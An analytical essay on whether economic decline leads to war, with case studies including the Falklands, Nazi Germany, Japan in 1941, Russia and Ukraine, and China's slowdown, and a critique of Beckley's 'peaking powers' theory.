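A leader who wants a crisis needs an opponent, and other governments can see when a country's economy is doing badly and avoid provoking it. Suppose that in good times rivals provoke a government into ten crises a decade, and it uses force in two of them. In bad times, it is twice as ready to fight and would use force in 40 percent of crises. Its rivals know this and provoke only five crises, so it again uses force twice. A researcher counting uses of force would see no effect of hard times, even though the leader had the cynical motives the theory describes.

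There is some evidence for this kind of avoidance. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* (2005) found qualified support for the idea that rivals of the United States behaved more cooperatively when the American economy was weak. Very strong countries have less reason to back away, as do countries whose governments have problems of their own, according to *Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement*, which uses data from 1946 to 2000. If that is right, avoidance should work worst in a worldwide slump, when leaders on both sides are in trouble.

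Accounting for opportunities to use force does not always support the theory, however. In *Modeling International Crises*, Meernik (2000) modeled both when crises arose and how presidents responded. He concluded that earlier researchers may have mistaken periods with many crises for periods when presidents were seeking conflict.

Results also depend on the sample. DiLorenzo, McBride and Ray (2016), in *Presidential political ambition and US foreign conflict behavior, 1816–2010*, found that US presidents who could seek re-election started more conflicts, whereas research on many countries finds that leaders hoping for re-election start fewer. In a study of 48 democracies with term limits, Zeigler et al. (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, found that recessions made conflict more likely, but only when the leader could run again. The recession result agrees with Hess and Orphanides.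 But Zeigler et al. also found that leaders in their final terms started more conflicts overall, so the wish for re-election can hardly be the main reason democracies use force.

Researchers have also measured hard times in different ways. In *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force* (2004), higher inflation made governments more likely to start disputes with long-standing rivals and less likely to start them with anyone else. By contrast, a study of riots and strikes summarized by Peace Science Digest found that troubled leaders tended to avoid traditional adversaries. In *Partisanship, macroeconomic policy, and US uses of force, 1949-1994* (1998), high unemployment made force more likely under Republican presidents and high inflation made it more likely under Democrats, because each party was reluctant to use the economic remedy for that problem. *Democracy and Diversion* applies similar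 reasoning to rich democracies from 1950 to 1997, and finds that governments without a solid majority, which struggle to pass economic reforms, started more disputes when the economy was poor.

Each of these conditions is plausible, but there are many, and a researcher who tries enough combinations will find some that fit the data by chance. Most of the studies also concern threats and minor clashes, and give little reason to think that an ordinary recession makes a full-scale war much more likely.

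### Argentina and the Falklands

Britain has held the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since 1833. Argentina invaded them on April 2, 1982, and Britain retook them by June 14. The fighting killed about 900 people, making it one of the smallest conflicts that researchers count as a war.

A military junta had ruled Argentina since 1976, and by 1982 the economy was in crisis. Output had fallen by more than 5 percent in 1981, inflation was above 100 percent a year, and the peso had lost most of its value against the dollar. On March 30 the police broke up a large union demonstration in Buenos Aires. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, and crowds in Buenos Aires cheered the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri. *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (Oakes 2006) is among the studies that explain the invasion as a response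 to domestic unrest.

Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino tested this in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (2019) against testimony that Argentina's government declassified in 2012. A commission under General Benjamín Rattenbach had questioned the junta, its ministers and its planners under oath soon after the war. According to the testimony, the junta made its formal decision on January 5, 1982, almost three months before the demonstration. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, had already secretly ordered a plan on December 15, 1981, telling his chief of operations to "take them but not necessarily to keep them". Galtieri became president a week later, and some historians think he had promised the navy the islands in return for its support.

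The junta intended to land in May but brought the date forward after a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another British island, led it to expect more British ships. It also prepared no publicity campaign, which is odd for a war meant to win over the public. The economy minister learned of the invasion after it had happened. Schenoni and colleagues also point out that the same regime had come within hours of attacking Chile in December 1978, when it was popular and Argentina had just won the soccer World Cup.

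The testimony makes it very unlikely that the junta invaded because of the March protests, but it does not rule out a broader domestic motive. The economy had been shrinking throughout 1981, so a government worried about its survival already had reason to act in December. Output also fell in 1978, which makes the near-war with Chile poor evidence that the regime was aggressive in good times. Officers answering to a commission of inquiry also had reason to deny that they had sent conscripts to die to make the junta more popular. Still, Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, reached a similar conclusion before the files were open. He chose the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should fit them easily, and found little support for it in either.

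Another explanation is that the junta did not expect Britain to fight. McClure (2004) takes this view in *The Falklands War*, and Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001) partly agree in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, although they note that the junta had weeks to withdraw while the British fleet sailed south. But Schenoni and colleagues found at least six Argentine intelligence reports from 1979 to 1981 that warned of a substantial British military response. After the landing, the junta rejected at least four proposals that could have prevented the fighting. The planning directive describes force as a way to make Britain negotiate, so the junta may have known that Britain could win and hoped that it would prefer to talk.

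Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen emphasize the balance of power. They argue that Argentina had its first reasonable chance of winning a battle for the islands, because British power had declined and Britain had announced cuts to its forces. The weak economy that mattered may therefore have been Britain's, which was just emerging from its worst recession since the 1930s. To save money, the government had decided to withdraw the navy's patrol ship from the South Atlantic. The balance of power doesn't explain the date of the invasion well, though, since the cuts would have made an attack easier later in 1982. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen blame the bad timing on failings within the Argentine military.

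Schenoni and colleagues' own explanation is relative decline. Argentina fell from the world's eighth-largest economy in 1960 to its 22nd in 1980, although its income per person rose substantially. They combine this with prospect theory, a theory from psychology that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid a loss. Many people would risk an even chance of losing $100 or nothing to avoid a certain loss of $50, but most would take a certain gain of $50 over an even chance of winning $100. Argentine schoolbooks taught that neighbors and foreign powers had taken parts of the country, and Argentine officers saw the islands as a loss to reverse.

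The decline had lasted for decades, so it cannot explain why Argentina attacked in 1982 in particular, and most declining countries never launch such an attack. Schenoni and colleagues accept that decline alone was not enough. They argue that it led to war because Argentina had a specific lost territory to recover and a handful of isolated officers made the decision. Galtieri's gamble, if it was one, failed. He lost the presidency within days of the surrender, and in 1986 a military court sentenced him to twelve years in prison for his conduct of the war.

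### How a slump changes votes

Economic decline might also lead to war by bringing different people to power. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2018) models why hardship could turn people against outsiders. In one example, dealing with a member of one's own group brings a certain gain of 0.5, while dealing with an outsider brings 1 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Dealing with outsiders brings more on average, so people who can withstand a few failures choose it. When the economy declines, a run of failures can push someone below the poverty line, so people stick to their own group.

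If groups deal with each other only when both sides are willing, the division between them can last after the economy recovers, because nobody gains by reaching out first. In the supporting data, Americans dislike the opposing party more in states with more unequal incomes, which is evidence about inequality, not decline. Avoiding outsiders is also very different from wanting to invade them.

In a 2013 paper, the economic historians Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939, a period that includes the Great Depression. They found that right-wing extremists gained votes where the economy had done badly over several years, and that growth in the election year mattered less. The effect was strongest in new democracies, in countries where extremists already had seats in parliament, and where the electoral system made it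 easy for small parties to win them.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch measured the average effect over a longer period, using about 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent, so a party with 10 percent would typically reach 13. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. In most countries, then, extremists gain a few seats after even a severe crisis but remain far from power.

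### The Nazi vote

Germany was an extreme case. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928, 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932. Over roughly the same years, industrial production fell by about 40 percent and registered unemployment rose to 6 million. But many of the unemployed voted for the Communists. Gary King and colleagues found that the Nazis gained most among people who were poor or afraid of poverty but still had work, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers.

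Government policy made the slump worse. From 1930 to 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by decree. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied four elections in about a thousand districts and found that the Nazi vote share was 2 to 5 percentage points higher where austerity was one standard deviation greater. They found the same pattern when they compared neighboring districts that had similar economies but lay on opposite sides of a state border and so had different tax and spending changes. Death rates also rose more where austerity was harsher, which suggests that the cuts harmed voters.

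Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied the German banking crisis of July 1931, which began with the collapse of Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks. Incomes fell more in cities whose firms depended on Danatbank, and the Nazi vote rose by about 3 percentage points more there than elsewhere. The bank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed him for the crisis. The extra votes came mostly from cities with a history of antisemitism. Hardship seems to have helped the Nazis most where people were already inclined to blame Jews for it.

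These estimates compare parts of Germany with one another. They cannot show how many votes the Nazis would have won without a depression, because it hit every part of the country. But a small difference could have mattered in the election of March 1933, when the Nazis and their nationalist allies won 51.9 percent of the vote. With 2 points less, they would not have had a majority. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues suggest that milder austerity might have prevented that majority. By the time of the election, though, Hitler was already chancellor, and his police and stormtroopers were arresting and beating his opponents.

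### From votes to war

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. In November 1932 their share of the vote fell to 33.1 percent, and they lost 2 million voters as the economy began to stabilize. President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians around him believed they could use Hitler's popularity and control him. Without the Depression, the Nazis would probably have been too small to be useful to those politicians. Even with it, Hindenburg and the politicians around him could have chosen differently. In Estonia, the head of government seized power in 1934 to keep a far-right movement from winning the coming elections.

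The step from taking power to going to war had even less to do with poverty. Hitler had written in the 1920s, years before the slump, that Germany should take land in the east. By 1939 Germany had almost no unemployment, and its income per person was about a fifth higher than in 1929. He therefore went to war while the economy was growing, and the timing depended on the race to rearm. Benito Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922, well before the Depression, and invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The authoritarian governments of Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Portugal did not attack their neighbors.

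Most countries that suffered in the Depression did not start wars. Income per person fell further in the United States than in Germany, and American voters turned to Franklin Roosevelt. The Socialist and Communist candidates together won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1932, and Congress later passed several laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars. Swedish voters brought in the Social Democrats. Chile lost most of its export income and changed governments several times in two years, but it did not go to war.

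Bolivia is a possible exception. It went to war with Paraguay in 1932, after the price of tin, its main export, had collapsed and its government had defaulted on its debts. The two countries fought over the Chaco, a dry lowland that many people wrongly believed to be rich in oil. Some historians think that President Daniel Salamanca wanted a victory to unite a divided country. But the two armies had already clashed there in 1928, so the depression did not start the dispute. The war killed as many as 100,000 people. Bolivia's generals removed Salamanca in 1934, and the country lost the war.

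The Depression may have contributed as much to war by weakening the countries that Germany later threatened. British defense spending fell to its interwar low in the early 1930s, and France cut its military budget as Germany began to rearm. Voters in both countries wanted money spent on jobs and remembered the last war. A democracy that grows poorer may have little desire to attack anyone, but its caution can still make war more likely if a hostile neighbor concludes that nobody will resist.

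## Fear of decline among great powers

By 1939 Germany had a lead in weapons, because it had started to rearm while Britain and France were still short of money. Hitler knew they were now catching up. A government in that position may decide that if war is coming anyway, it is better to fight soon. Political scientists call a war that starts for this reason a preventive war. A country can start one because it expects its rivals to gain on it, even if it is neither poor nor getting poorer.

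In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy traced the motive for preventive war to leaders' belief that a rival's military strength is growing faster than their own, and their fear of what will happen once it overtakes them. He distinguished prevention from preemption, in which a government strikes first because it expects an attack very soon. Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in 1967 was preemptive, and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive.

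### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

Suppose two states share 100 in each of two periods. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The first state has a 60 percent chance of winning now, so it expects 110 from fighting (60 percent of 200, less 10). Its rival expects 70 (40 percent of 200, less 10). Peace would save the 20 that war wastes, so there ought to be a deal that both prefer.

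Now suppose the first state's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent by the second period. War would then be worth nothing to it (10 percent of 100, less 10), so its rival will be able to keep everything. The rival can offer it the whole 100 today, but that is less than the 110 it expects from attacking now. The rival would gladly promise it another 10 from the second period, because that would still leave the rival with 90 instead of the 70 it expects from war. But both governments know that the rival will have no reason to pay once it is strong, so the first state attacks.

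If the first state's chance of winning will fall only to 30 percent, it could still get 20 by fighting in the second period, so its rival will have to leave it at least that much. The rival can therefore prevent war by giving it 90 or more today. With these numbers, this works as long as the chance does not fall below 20 percent.

The example assumes that the rising state will take everything it can get once it is strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when war follows even if the rising state promises as much as it credibly can. The rising state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 80 in the second period (90 percent of 100, less 10). The first state could therefore get at most 20 in that period and 120 in all, which is better than war. But if its chance of winning today were 70 percent, war would be worth 130, more than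 any credible promise could give it.

Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more, between one round of bargaining and the next, than peace would save. Take two states that will go on sharing the same income indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. Let d be the fraction of that income that a war would destroy for good, and let D be the fall in one state's chance of winning before the next round. That state attacks if

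D(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of everything, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the fall has to be more than 25 points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough, which is one reason to expect few preventive wars between countries with large nuclear arsenals.

Economic growth alone rarely shifts power that fast. If two countries start with equal output, and one grows 1 percent a year and the other 5 percent, the slower one's share of their combined output is 49 percent after one year and about 45 percent after five. A country declining at that pace can keep making small concessions, each less damaging to it than a war would be. A rearmament program, a new railway or the loss of an oil supply can shift power much faster.

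Absolute decline can matter because of a different problem that Powell describes, the cost of staying armed. Suppose two states split 100 a year equally for ten years, and each must spend 15 a year to deter the other. Peace leaves each with 35 a year, or 350 in total. War gives each an even chance of winning all 1,000 and no longer needing arms, which is worth 500 minus the cost of the war. Both will therefore prefer to fight if the war costs each of them less than 150. If a country's output shrinks while its rival's army does not, deterrence takes a larger share of that output each year.

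Dale Copeland developed the argument furthest in his 2000 book *The Origins of Major War*. He argued that a state is most likely to start a major war when it has the strongest army but expects a deep decline it cannot reverse. He considered the danger greatest when that state is also behind in population and resources, because then it cannot hope to recover by growing.

Many governments have faced such a decline without attacking. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, and no democracy has ever started one. The claim about democracies is probably too strong, since Levy later cited Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt when discussing the preventive motive. He also pointed out that a declining state has other choices, such as finding allies or rebuilding its industry.

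### Germany in 1914

Germany's economy was growing before the First World War, by about 3.5 percent a year in the 1890s and about 3 percent a year after 1900. But its generals feared Russia, which had more than twice Germany's population and was using French loans to build railways toward the German border. Russia was also enlarging its army, and the generals expected it to finish by about 1917. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize, and faster Russian trains would ruin the plan. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

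This is close to Powell's model. The shift was large and would take only a few years, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use its new strength. But the shift was mostly military. Russia's output had been growing at about the same rate as Germany's, and its income per person was still less than half the German level. If falling behind economically had been the main fear, Germany would have had more reason to worry about the United States than about Russia.

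Germany had also passed up a better opportunity to attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution. German leaders became much more worried over the following years, as Russia recovered.

The historian Fritz Fischer considered the First World War an unprovoked war of aggression, not a preventive war, because his definition of preventive war requires that the other side actually be planning to attack within a few years. Levy replied that the attacker's beliefs are what matter, but he acknowledged that a government that wants a war for other reasons will try to present it as preventive. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg insisted that the army let Russia mobilize first, so that Britain and the German Social Democrats would see the war as defensive.

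Bethmann Hollweg had reason to worry about the Social Democrats, who became the largest party in parliament in 1912. Many historians think the German elite wanted a war partly to hold off change at home. Levy suggests that preventive and diversionary motives may often occur together, because economic decline weakens a country's army and its leaders' hold on power at the same time. Germany's leaders seem to have had both motives in 1914 without the economic decline.

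### Germany in 1939

In November 1937 Hitler told his military commanders that Germany would have to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that its rivals would have rearmed and its own weapons would be out of date. In August 1939 he told them that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. Germans were richer on average than in 1929, but rearmament was using up the country's steel and the foreign currency it needed for imports.

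Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, find it puzzling that Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak but rising states, went to war. According to the models of Fearon and Powell, both should have kept the peace and waited until they were stronger. Monteiro and Debs object that earlier theories leave out how the international economy affects a country's growth. If other countries control the raw materials and markets that a rising state needs, it may expect its rise to end while those countries are still ahead, so waiting does not help.

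Britain's decision to fight also fits the commitment problem better than it fits a misunderstanding. After Hitler occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that they knew what he wanted. Powell quotes a letter written a few days before the war in which Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Earlier concessions had also shifted the balance of power toward Germany. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take the border region where Czechoslovakia had its fortifications, and six months later Germany took the rest of the Czech lands, including one of Europe's largest arms makers.

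But Germany's chances of winning a war were shrinking because of its own behavior. Britain was rearming because Hitler was, and Germany was short of foreign currency because he was spending it on weapons. Fear of decline helps explain why he attacked in 1939 instead of 1943, but it explains much less about why he wanted a war, which he had planned for since the 1920s.

### Japan from 1931 to 1941

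Japan's exports fell by about half in value between 1929 and 1931, partly because Americans stopped buying silk, and many farming families were left destitute. In September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, a region of northeastern China, blew up a section of railway and used the explosion as an excuse to conquer the territory. They acted without orders from Tokyo. The slump seems to have made the conquest more popular, but the officers also wanted Manchuria's coal, iron and farmland to prepare for a larger war.

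Other countries then closed their markets. The United States had raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain and its empire began to favor one another's goods in 1932. In 1933 India set a duty of 75 percent on cotton cloth from outside the empire. Japanese nationalists took these barriers as proof that a country without an empire could not rely on trade. Yet Japan had let its currency fall steeply, and it soon sold more cotton cloth abroad than Britain. Japan's income per person in 1940 was about 40 percent higher than in 1929. So Japan was poorer when it took Manchuria, but not when it attacked China in 1937 or the United States in 1941.

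In 1941, Japanese leaders feared a sudden decline. In July, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies took similar steps. The United States had supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil, and its reserves would last less than two years. The United States had also begun an enormous shipbuilding program. Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one at the end of 1941 and would fall to about 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

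The attack on Pearl Harbor is one of the best cases for the theory. The balance of power was about to shift quickly, and a settlement would have left Japan dependent on American oil, which Washington could cut off again. The United States wanted Japan out of China and had little reason to believe that Japan would stay out once it had replenished its oil. Levy suggests that both countries had preventive motives, because Japan feared losing its dominance in Asia and the United States feared losing its position in the world.

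Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is weaker evidence that growing poorer leads to war. The Americans imposed the embargo because Japan was conquering its neighbors, so the economic threat was largely a result of Japan's own expansion. Japan's leaders could have ended the threat by withdrawing. They also knew that the United States had a far larger economy, and they gambled that it would settle after a few early defeats.

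### Beckley's peaking powers

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power slows down. *Danger Falling Powers*, published in The American Interest in 2018, described the danger of a country that peaks before fulfilling its ambitions. In 2021 Beckley and the historian Hal Brands developed the idea in *China Is a Declining Power*, published in Foreign Policy, and traced it back to ancient Athens, which became more belligerent when it feared losing its naval advantage over Sparta.

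Beckley (2023) argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* that rapid growth gives a country the means to challenge the existing order and a long slowdown gives it the motive. According to *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley 2023), growth raises the ambitions of the country's leaders and the expectations of its citizens, and it alarms rivals. When growth slows, the leaders worry about unrest at home and attack from abroad, while they still have a strong army. In terms of the commitment problem, a peaking power is a country whose chance of winning a war is as high as it will ever be.

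In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley examines great powers of the past 150 years whose economies grew at least 3.5 percent a year for at least a decade, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen and concluded that none quietly accepted slower growth. They cracked down on dissent and expanded abroad.

| Peaking power | What Beckley counts as expansion | War with other states |
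|---|---|---|
| United States, late 1800s | Tariffs, a large navy, annexations in Latin America and Asia | Attacked Spain in 1898 |
| Russia, around 1900 | Railways, 170,000 troops in Manchuria and Korea | Japan attacked it in 1904 |
| Germany, between the world wars | Conquest in Europe | Attacked Poland in 1939 |
| Japan, between the world wars | Conquest in Asia | Attacked China in 1937 and the United States in 1941 |
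| France, from the 1970s | 14,000 troops in former African colonies, a dozen interventions | Started none against a major power |
| Japan, from the 1970s | Foreign investment, new aircraft and ships, longer naval patrols | None |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressure on neighbors to join a trade bloc, annexation of Crimea | Sent troops into Ukraine in 2014 |

Beckley adds two conditions that make violence more likely. The first is closing foreign markets. A slowing power can try to trade and invest its way out of trouble if the world economy is open, but it may have to force its way into markets that are closing. The second is a state-led economy. Where the government owns or protects the big firms, reform would bankrupt some of its own supporters, so leaders prefer to use state power to find those firms resources and customers abroad. Beckley says that every state-dominated economy that faced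 closing markets resorted to military coercion or conquest, and he lists Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia.

### Problems with the evidence

Most of these countries did not grow poorer. A country that grew 4 percent a year for ten years and then 2 percent a year for the next ten meets Beckley's rule, even though its output is 80 percent larger at the end. Americans were richer on average in 1898 than in 1880, and the Japanese were richer in 1980 than in 1970. Incomes did fall in Germany and Japan, but they had recovered before those countries' largest wars. The cases are evidence about disappointed expectations and offer little support for the idea that poverty drives nations to war.

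"Expansion" is also a broad category. When Japan's growth slowed in the 1970s, it bought mines, companies and real estate abroad and extended its naval patrols to 1,000 miles from its coast. Beckley counts this as expansion, along with the conquest of Manchuria. By Beckley's definition, a country that invests abroad and modernizes its navy has not accepted slower growth, though most people would not call its actions aggression. The last column of the table is the relevant one for whether a slowdown leads to war, and the record there is mixed.

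The Russian case of 1904 is awkward because Japan attacked Russia. Levy suggests that Japan may have feared the completion of Russia's railroad in Manchuria, which would make the war a preventive one by the rising side. Russia's expansion contributed to the war, but Japan, whose rise had not stalled, started it.

The biggest problem is the lack of comparison cases, since rapid growth seldom lasts two decades and nearly every fast-growing great power slows at some point. Great powers also expanded for other reasons. Britain and France took over much of Africa in the same years that the United States was building its navy, although neither economy had been growing fast and then suddenly stalled. Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1871, in a period of industrial growth.

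The two risk factors probably explain more than the slowdown does. Japan is the best example, since it conquered its neighbors after one slowdown and invested in them after another. But by the 1970s Japan was also a democracy and an American ally with a constitution that renounced war, so the comparison can't show that open markets made the difference. Five violent dictatorships are too few to separate the effect of slower growth from the effect of dictatorship.

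Brands and Beckley used Germany in 1914 as a main example, but German growth had not fallen by anything like half. In the abstract of his 2023 article, which Lewis (2023) reprinted in *War Effort*, Beckley names American imperialism, the Second World War and Russia's 2014 aggression against Ukraine, but not Germany in 1914. To his credit, he seems to have dropped his most famous case when he adopted a stricter rule.

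### Russia and Ukraine

Beckley traces the 2014 Ukraine crisis to the global financial crisis. Russia's economy had grown by about 8 percent a year in the 2000s thanks to high commodity prices. When prices fell after 2008, Vladimir Putin's popularity fell too, and he began pressing former Soviet republics to join a customs union led by Moscow. The pressure on Ukraine helped set off the protests that brought down its president in February 2014, and Russia then annexed Crimea.

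The dates fit this explanation poorly, although it is plausible. Oil had risen back above $100 a barrel by 2011 and stayed near that level until the summer of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russian growth had slowed to less than 2 percent in 2013, but incomes were close to their highest level ever. Russia had also gone to war with Georgia in August 2008, a few weeks after the price of oil hit its all-time high. Foreign markets were not obviously closing either, since Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012.

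Another kind of relative decline may matter more. Ukraine was about to sign a trade agreement with the European Union, and Russian leaders feared that Ukraine would permanently leave their sphere of influence. This was the sort of sudden shift that is dangerous in Powell's model, and it would have happened whatever the price of oil.

### Great powers that gave way

Beckley's work appears to conflict with that of Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent. In a 2011 article, they studied great powers since 1870 that had dropped in the ranking of the largest economies and stayed lower for at least five years. In at least 11 of the 18 cases, and perhaps as many as 15, the declining power retrenched by reducing its commitments, cutting military spending or relying more on allies.

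Britain is the usual example of a great power in decline. As Germany and the United States grew, it made an alliance with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, and brought warships home from distant stations. It also accepted American dominance in the Western Hemisphere. A preventive war against the United States would have been hopeless, and British leaders could tolerate what the Americans wanted. They were much less willing to accept a German victory over France, and in 1914 Britain went to war.

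Retrenchment is also what Powell's model implies when power shifts slowly enough for small concessions to keep pace.

Beckley answers that declining and peaking powers are different. A declining power often has to retrench to stay solvent, and a power that is still growing fast can wait. A peaking power still has the strength to act but believes it will soon lose that strength. The distinction is reasonable, and the numerical rule makes it somewhat more precise. But the distinction also makes the theory hard to refute unless someone can say in advance when a peaking power becomes a declining one.

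The Soviet Union only partly fits Beckley's theory. Its economy grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 2 percent or less from the late 1970s, according to most Western estimates. RAND, an American research institute, lists it with the Ottoman Empire and imperial Spain among the great powers that fell behind for good. At first the Soviet Union behaved as Beckley would expect, spending heavily on weapons and invading Afghanistan in 1979. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, announced a cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988 and had withdrawn the army from Afghanistan by February 1989. Later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, though hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were stationed there.

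Economic trouble was one of the main reasons the Soviet Union retreated from the Cold War. It was spending perhaps 15 percent of its output on its military, against about 6 percent in the United States, and could not keep that up. Powell's argument about the cost of staying armed implies that such a country might prefer war, but Gorbachev reduced the threat by negotiating arms treaties instead. Nuclear weapons helped keep the peace, since they made war with the United States suicidal and meant that nobody was likely to invade a weakened Soviet Union. Gorbachev's own views also mattered. A leader with the same economy and the views of his predecessors might have held on to Eastern Europe by force, though it's hard to see him attacking the West.

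### China's slowdown

Beckley developed his theory largely as a warning about China. He writes that China's economic growth fell from 15 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and that many economists believe the true 2019 rate was about half the official one. The working-age population is shrinking, debt is more than three times the size of the economy, and rich countries are restricting trade. In *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (2025), he cites an estimate that the collapse of the property market has destroyed $18 trillion of household wealth since 2020, or about $13,000 per person. GDP per person rose during those years, so China may be an important case of wealth and income moving in opposite directions.

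China's natural wealth is shrinking too. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes severe depletion of the deep aquifers under the North China Plain, a major farming region. It also reports that more than 60 percent of China's lending to foreign governments is now to borrowers in financial distress.

China has become more assertive abroad as its growth has slowed. According to Beckley, it tripled its foreign investment and quintupled its overseas lending in the 2010s, built warships faster than any country since the Second World War, and put military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. It had been more conciliatory in the 1990s and early 2000s, when its economy was growing faster. Beckley expects slower growth to make China even more aggressive, especially toward Taiwan, because it is a state-led dictatorship and foreign markets are closing to it.

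A theory based on relative power would count China as rising over the same decade. According to Beckley's own figures, China's output rose from 41 percent of America's in 2010 to 70 percent in 2020, so its growth halved in the period when it was gaining most on its main rival. The share fell to 64 percent in 2024, but that figure is in dollars, and the fall mostly reflects exchange rates and American inflation. Adjusted for inflation, output grew by about 23 percent in China and 15 percent in the United States between 2020 and 2024. *Peak China?* (Agee 2025) argues that a country has peaked only if others are growing faster or more efficiently. On the simplest measure of growth, the United States is not growing faster than China.

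Growing strength is an alternative explanation for China's behavior, since a country with few warships can't patrol distant reefs however anxious its leaders are. ChinaMed (2026) published letters to the journal *International Security*, one of which argues that China has accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown, whether or not its goals have changed.

Xi Jinping's beliefs are therefore crucial. In Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China*, Evan Medeiros argues that Xi still thinks China is rising and acts accordingly. If so, he isn't under pressure to act before China weakens and can be patient about Taiwan. As evidence that Xi fears decline, Beckley cites speeches in which he warned party members of a Soviet-style collapse, and the censorship of bad economic news. But a leader can warn against collapse to keep officials in line, and can worry about his party's survival while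 staying confident about his country's power.

A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) praised Brands and Beckley for drawing attention to China's slowdown, but disputed their comparison of the coming decade to the years before 1914 and 1941. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* opposes basing American strategy on the idea that China's power has peaked.

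Agee considers three responses to the slowdown: reform, collapse, and nationalist mobilization against an outside enemy. He calls reform the more plausible path but later describes mobilization as perhaps the most likely, an inconsistency that reflects how uncertain the outcome is. He also expects China to apply pressure short of war. An invasion of Taiwan would be about as difficult as the Normandy landings, and a failed one could bring down the Communist Party. In Levy's terms, China may lack an important condition for preventive war, a good chance of winning now with acceptable losses.

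Beckley advises the United States to place missiles and armed drones near Taiwan immediately and to restrict sales of the most advanced technology. The second recommendation is in tension with his own theory, because export controls close markets, which is one of his two risk factors. He recognizes the danger and opposes a full technological embargo. The experience of 1941 suggests that it can be hard to tell in advance whether restrictions will contain a country or corner it, especially for the side imposing them.

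### Stagnation everywhere

In his 2025 essay, Beckley extended the argument to the whole world. He thinks no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the balance of power. China is peaking, while Japan, Russia and most of Europe stalled more than a decade ago. He expects trouble in the short run, because stagnating states such as Russia and China are arming and want territory they regard as lost. Both have quintupled their military spending relative to the United States and its allies since 2000, and some of the places they might seize are nearly twice as rich per person.

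He is more hopeful about the long run. He cites Graham Allison's finding that seven of ten confrontations between a rising power and a ruling one over the past 250 years ended in war. If no powers are rising, that cause of war disappears. In an April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, he said stagnation could make war more or less likely.

His forecast depends on growth staying slow. He expects AI to add about one percentage point a year to growth. If it adds much more in some countries than in others, those countries could again gain on their rivals quickly.

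Aging populations may also make great powers less likely to go to war, an idea the political scientist Mark Haas calls the geriatric peace. Older societies have fewer young men to send to war and larger pension bills, and their voters tend to avoid risks. Just before the First World War, the median age in the major powers was in the mid-20s. Today it is above 40 in all of them except the United States, where it is just below 40. Japan and Germany, two of the oldest, have been among the most reluctant to fight, but both have also relied on American protection since the 1950s. Russia had an aging and shrinking population when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and has kept its army staffed by paying recruits many times the average wage in the poorer regions.

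## Whether downturns come before wars

Beckley started from slowdowns and looked at what each country did next, and most other arguments about great powers rest on a few famous wars. Testing whether economic trouble usually comes before a war requires a full list of wars and growth figures for the years before each one. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt at this. Its main aim was to measure the damage wars do, but the researchers first had to check whether the economies were already in trouble when the fighting began.

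### Locating the wars

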